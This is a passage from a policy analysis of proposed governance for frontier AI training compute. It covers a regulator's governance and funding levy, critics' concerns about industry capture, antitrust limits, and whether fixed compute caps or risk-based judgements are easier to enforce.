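Under Thomas's proposal, new independent governors would need approval from both a majority of industry governors and a majority of sitting independent governors. This should keep out candidates who are too friendly to industry, and Thomas argues that it would also produce governors whom companies respect. However, it gives developers a veto over the people who oversee them, so a candidate known for strictness might never get a seat. The first independent governors would not face this veto, because the law would name them or create a committee to choose them.

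The design also relies on rivalry between members. Thomas expects them to want strict enforcement against competitors, since each rule burdens some companies more than others. This rivalry could help an authority catch a developer that exceeded its allowance, but it would help much less in setting a single ceiling for everyone, because every developer would want a higher one.

Thomas would pay technical staff about $1 million a year and fund this through a levy on compute providers, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. No single developer could then threaten much of the budget. The levy's revenue would still rise with the allowance, but less sharply if the levy also covered other uses of compute. If the training runs covered by the allowance made up a tenth of all the compute subject to the levy, growth of 0.3 OOM a year instead of 0.2 would increase next year's training compute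 by 26 per cent but the levy's revenue by only 2.6 per cent.

The levy would still tie the regulator's budget to the growth of the AI industry. Thomas would set upper and lower limits on the levy as a percentage of compute spending, but if the percentage stayed the same, revenue would double when spending doubled. Compute providers and developers also overlap. Google, for example, rents out computing power and trains frontier models. The law would have to apply the levy to chips that companies use themselves, or developers with their own data centres would escape it.

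Nguyen and colleagues prefer to split the money by purpose. Industry could pay for shared testing tools, but AI companies would not fund the work of defining what "safe" or "tested" means. Applied to a compute authority, this would mean using public or charitable money to write the method for counting compute. That would probably be affordable, since writing a method costs far less than testing every model. Nguyen and colleagues would also have developers commit money and access together for several years, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

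### Objections to each design

Some critics think the leading companies want rules that will hold back their rivals. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that talk of slowing the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Axios adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would struggle.

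Thomas replies that taking part would cost very little compared with frontier compute. That is probably true for a company about to train a frontier model, but a process that costs little to join can still have hostile rules. The Standards Authority deserves more suspicion here than the other designs because its three founders would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. Meta and many open-source developers would probably escape the first round, but the rules could apply to them later. For this reason, Thomas would leave the membership threshold to the supervisor.

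Anthropic's conduct is some evidence that it is sincere. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work. A company that only wanted to obstruct competitors would have little reason to slow itself down first. Still, the announcement may not have been costly. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, though one morning's price is weak evidence of the long-term effect.

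Other critics expect self-regulation to be too weak. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner called it "not viable", and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted independent audits and a precise plan for moving from voluntary to mandatory rules. Thomas's reasoning supports their concern when applied to the Standards Authority, which would have no supervisor. In Thomas's design, a self-regulator keeps writing rules because its supervisor will write them if it doesn't.

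It would also struggle to set compute allowances. Competitors that agree to limit their own growth may break antitrust law, and Thomas wants Congress to make an exception for cooperation on safety. Amodei (2026) accepted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Without that support, the three companies could probably still agree on how to test a model, but a joint cap on training compute would be much riskier for them.

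Thomas expects any government agency to follow the party in power, because American presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Recent events at the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), support this. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its first choice of director because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that the next director resigned after about three months. Concern about the revolving door can justify rejecting a candidate, but a government in dispute with the candidate's former employer can also use it as a pretext.

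Thomas's board would have some protection from political interference, since the president could not dismiss its members. But the supervisor could veto candidates, edit the board's rules and refuse its budget. The design would make interference slower and more visible, but would not prevent it.

Agencies can also be too small for their task. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which CAISI must test every frontier model, but developers may release a model if the tests are not finished by a deadline. The strength of the requirement therefore depends on whether CAISI has enough staff to finish the tests in time. The institute also notes that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

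Amodei's proposals include two protections against a weak or captured federal regulator. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the rules. A developer would then gain less from persuading one federal body to be lenient. Mowshowitz agrees with both ideas but thinks liability alone is not enough.

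### Fixed rules and judgement

AI Futures Project argues that a limit on compute is harder to corrupt than a limit on risk. A company could bribe officials to ignore a breach of a compute rule, but investigators could check the company's records against the rule. If an assessor decided that a company's risk was acceptable, nobody could prove that the judgement was biased. A government could also use such judgements to punish a company it disliked.

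The argument about risk judgements is convincing. AI Futures Project gives the example of a rule that limits each company's existential risk to 1 per cent a month. Suppose an assessor reports 1 per cent when the true figure is 2 per cent. The chance of a year without a catastrophe would be 89 per cent if the assessor were right and 78 per cent at the true risk. These chances are so close that a year without a catastrophe gives hardly any evidence about the assessor's honesty. By contrast, a training run that exceeded its allowance by 10 per cent should show up in complete compute logs.

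But someone still has to decide how strict the rule should be. For example, a rule could require developers to wait before using a new model for AI research. Inspectors could check this fairly easily because it depends on dates, although they would have to decide which uses count as research. Anthropic now waits 14 days. Parekh notes that Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while AI Futures Project suggests about nine months. The table converts these periods into gaps in ability, using METR's estimate that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

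| Waiting period | How much longer the tasks of the newest models would be than those of the models used for research |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 times |
| 60 to 90 days | 1.5 to 1.8 times |
| 9 months | 5.7 times |

All three versions are about equally easy to check, but the longest would restrict developers far more than the shortest, so developers would lobby mainly over the length. Even people who don't sell AI models disagree about such choices. Members of AI Futures Project differ on when AI will fully automate software engineering, with median estimates from 2027 to 2030. Some of them think slowing the frontier aggressively today would clearly be good, while others expect it to be neutral or only slightly good.

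A compute rule can also be easy to check because it leaves out efficiency gains, the hardest part to estimate. One example is a limit of 0.2 OOM a year on physical compute. If efficiency gains are tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, effective compute would still grow by 1.2 OOM a year, or about 16-fold. Growth would probably be slower than that, since a strict limit would also reduce the experiments that produce efficiency gains. If the authority counted the gains, it would again rely on a disputed estimate.

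A legislature could avoid yearly lobbying by fixing the growth rate in law. This works better than a yearly decision only if the legislature's error in setting the rate is smaller than the bias that developers would introduce. If the law allowed 0.2 OOM a year when only 0.1 was safe, compute would outgrow the safe level as quickly as if developers had persuaded an authority to allow 0.1 OOM more than was safe every year. A fixed rate also would not adjust to new evidence that models have become more dangerous.

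AI Futures Project thinks a limit on risk would be the best regime if a government can run it well. It argues that restricting research to a constant share of compute gains most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak, when that time is less valuable. A risk limit would slow companies more as their models became more dangerous, and would reward them for choosing safer methods. The project recommends starting with simpler rules because good risk assessment requires preparation and competent assessors.

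An intermediate option is to set the compute allowance by formula. The law could, for example, reduce the allowance automatically when a capability index rose faster than a set rate. AI Futures Project would include some private tests in such an index to make it harder to game. Officials would then have less to decide each year, but someone would have to choose the tests, replace those that had become too easy and decide how much the allowance should change in response to the index. Companies would try to influence those choices, much as the experts in 2024 said companies were trying to set the agenda for AI policy.
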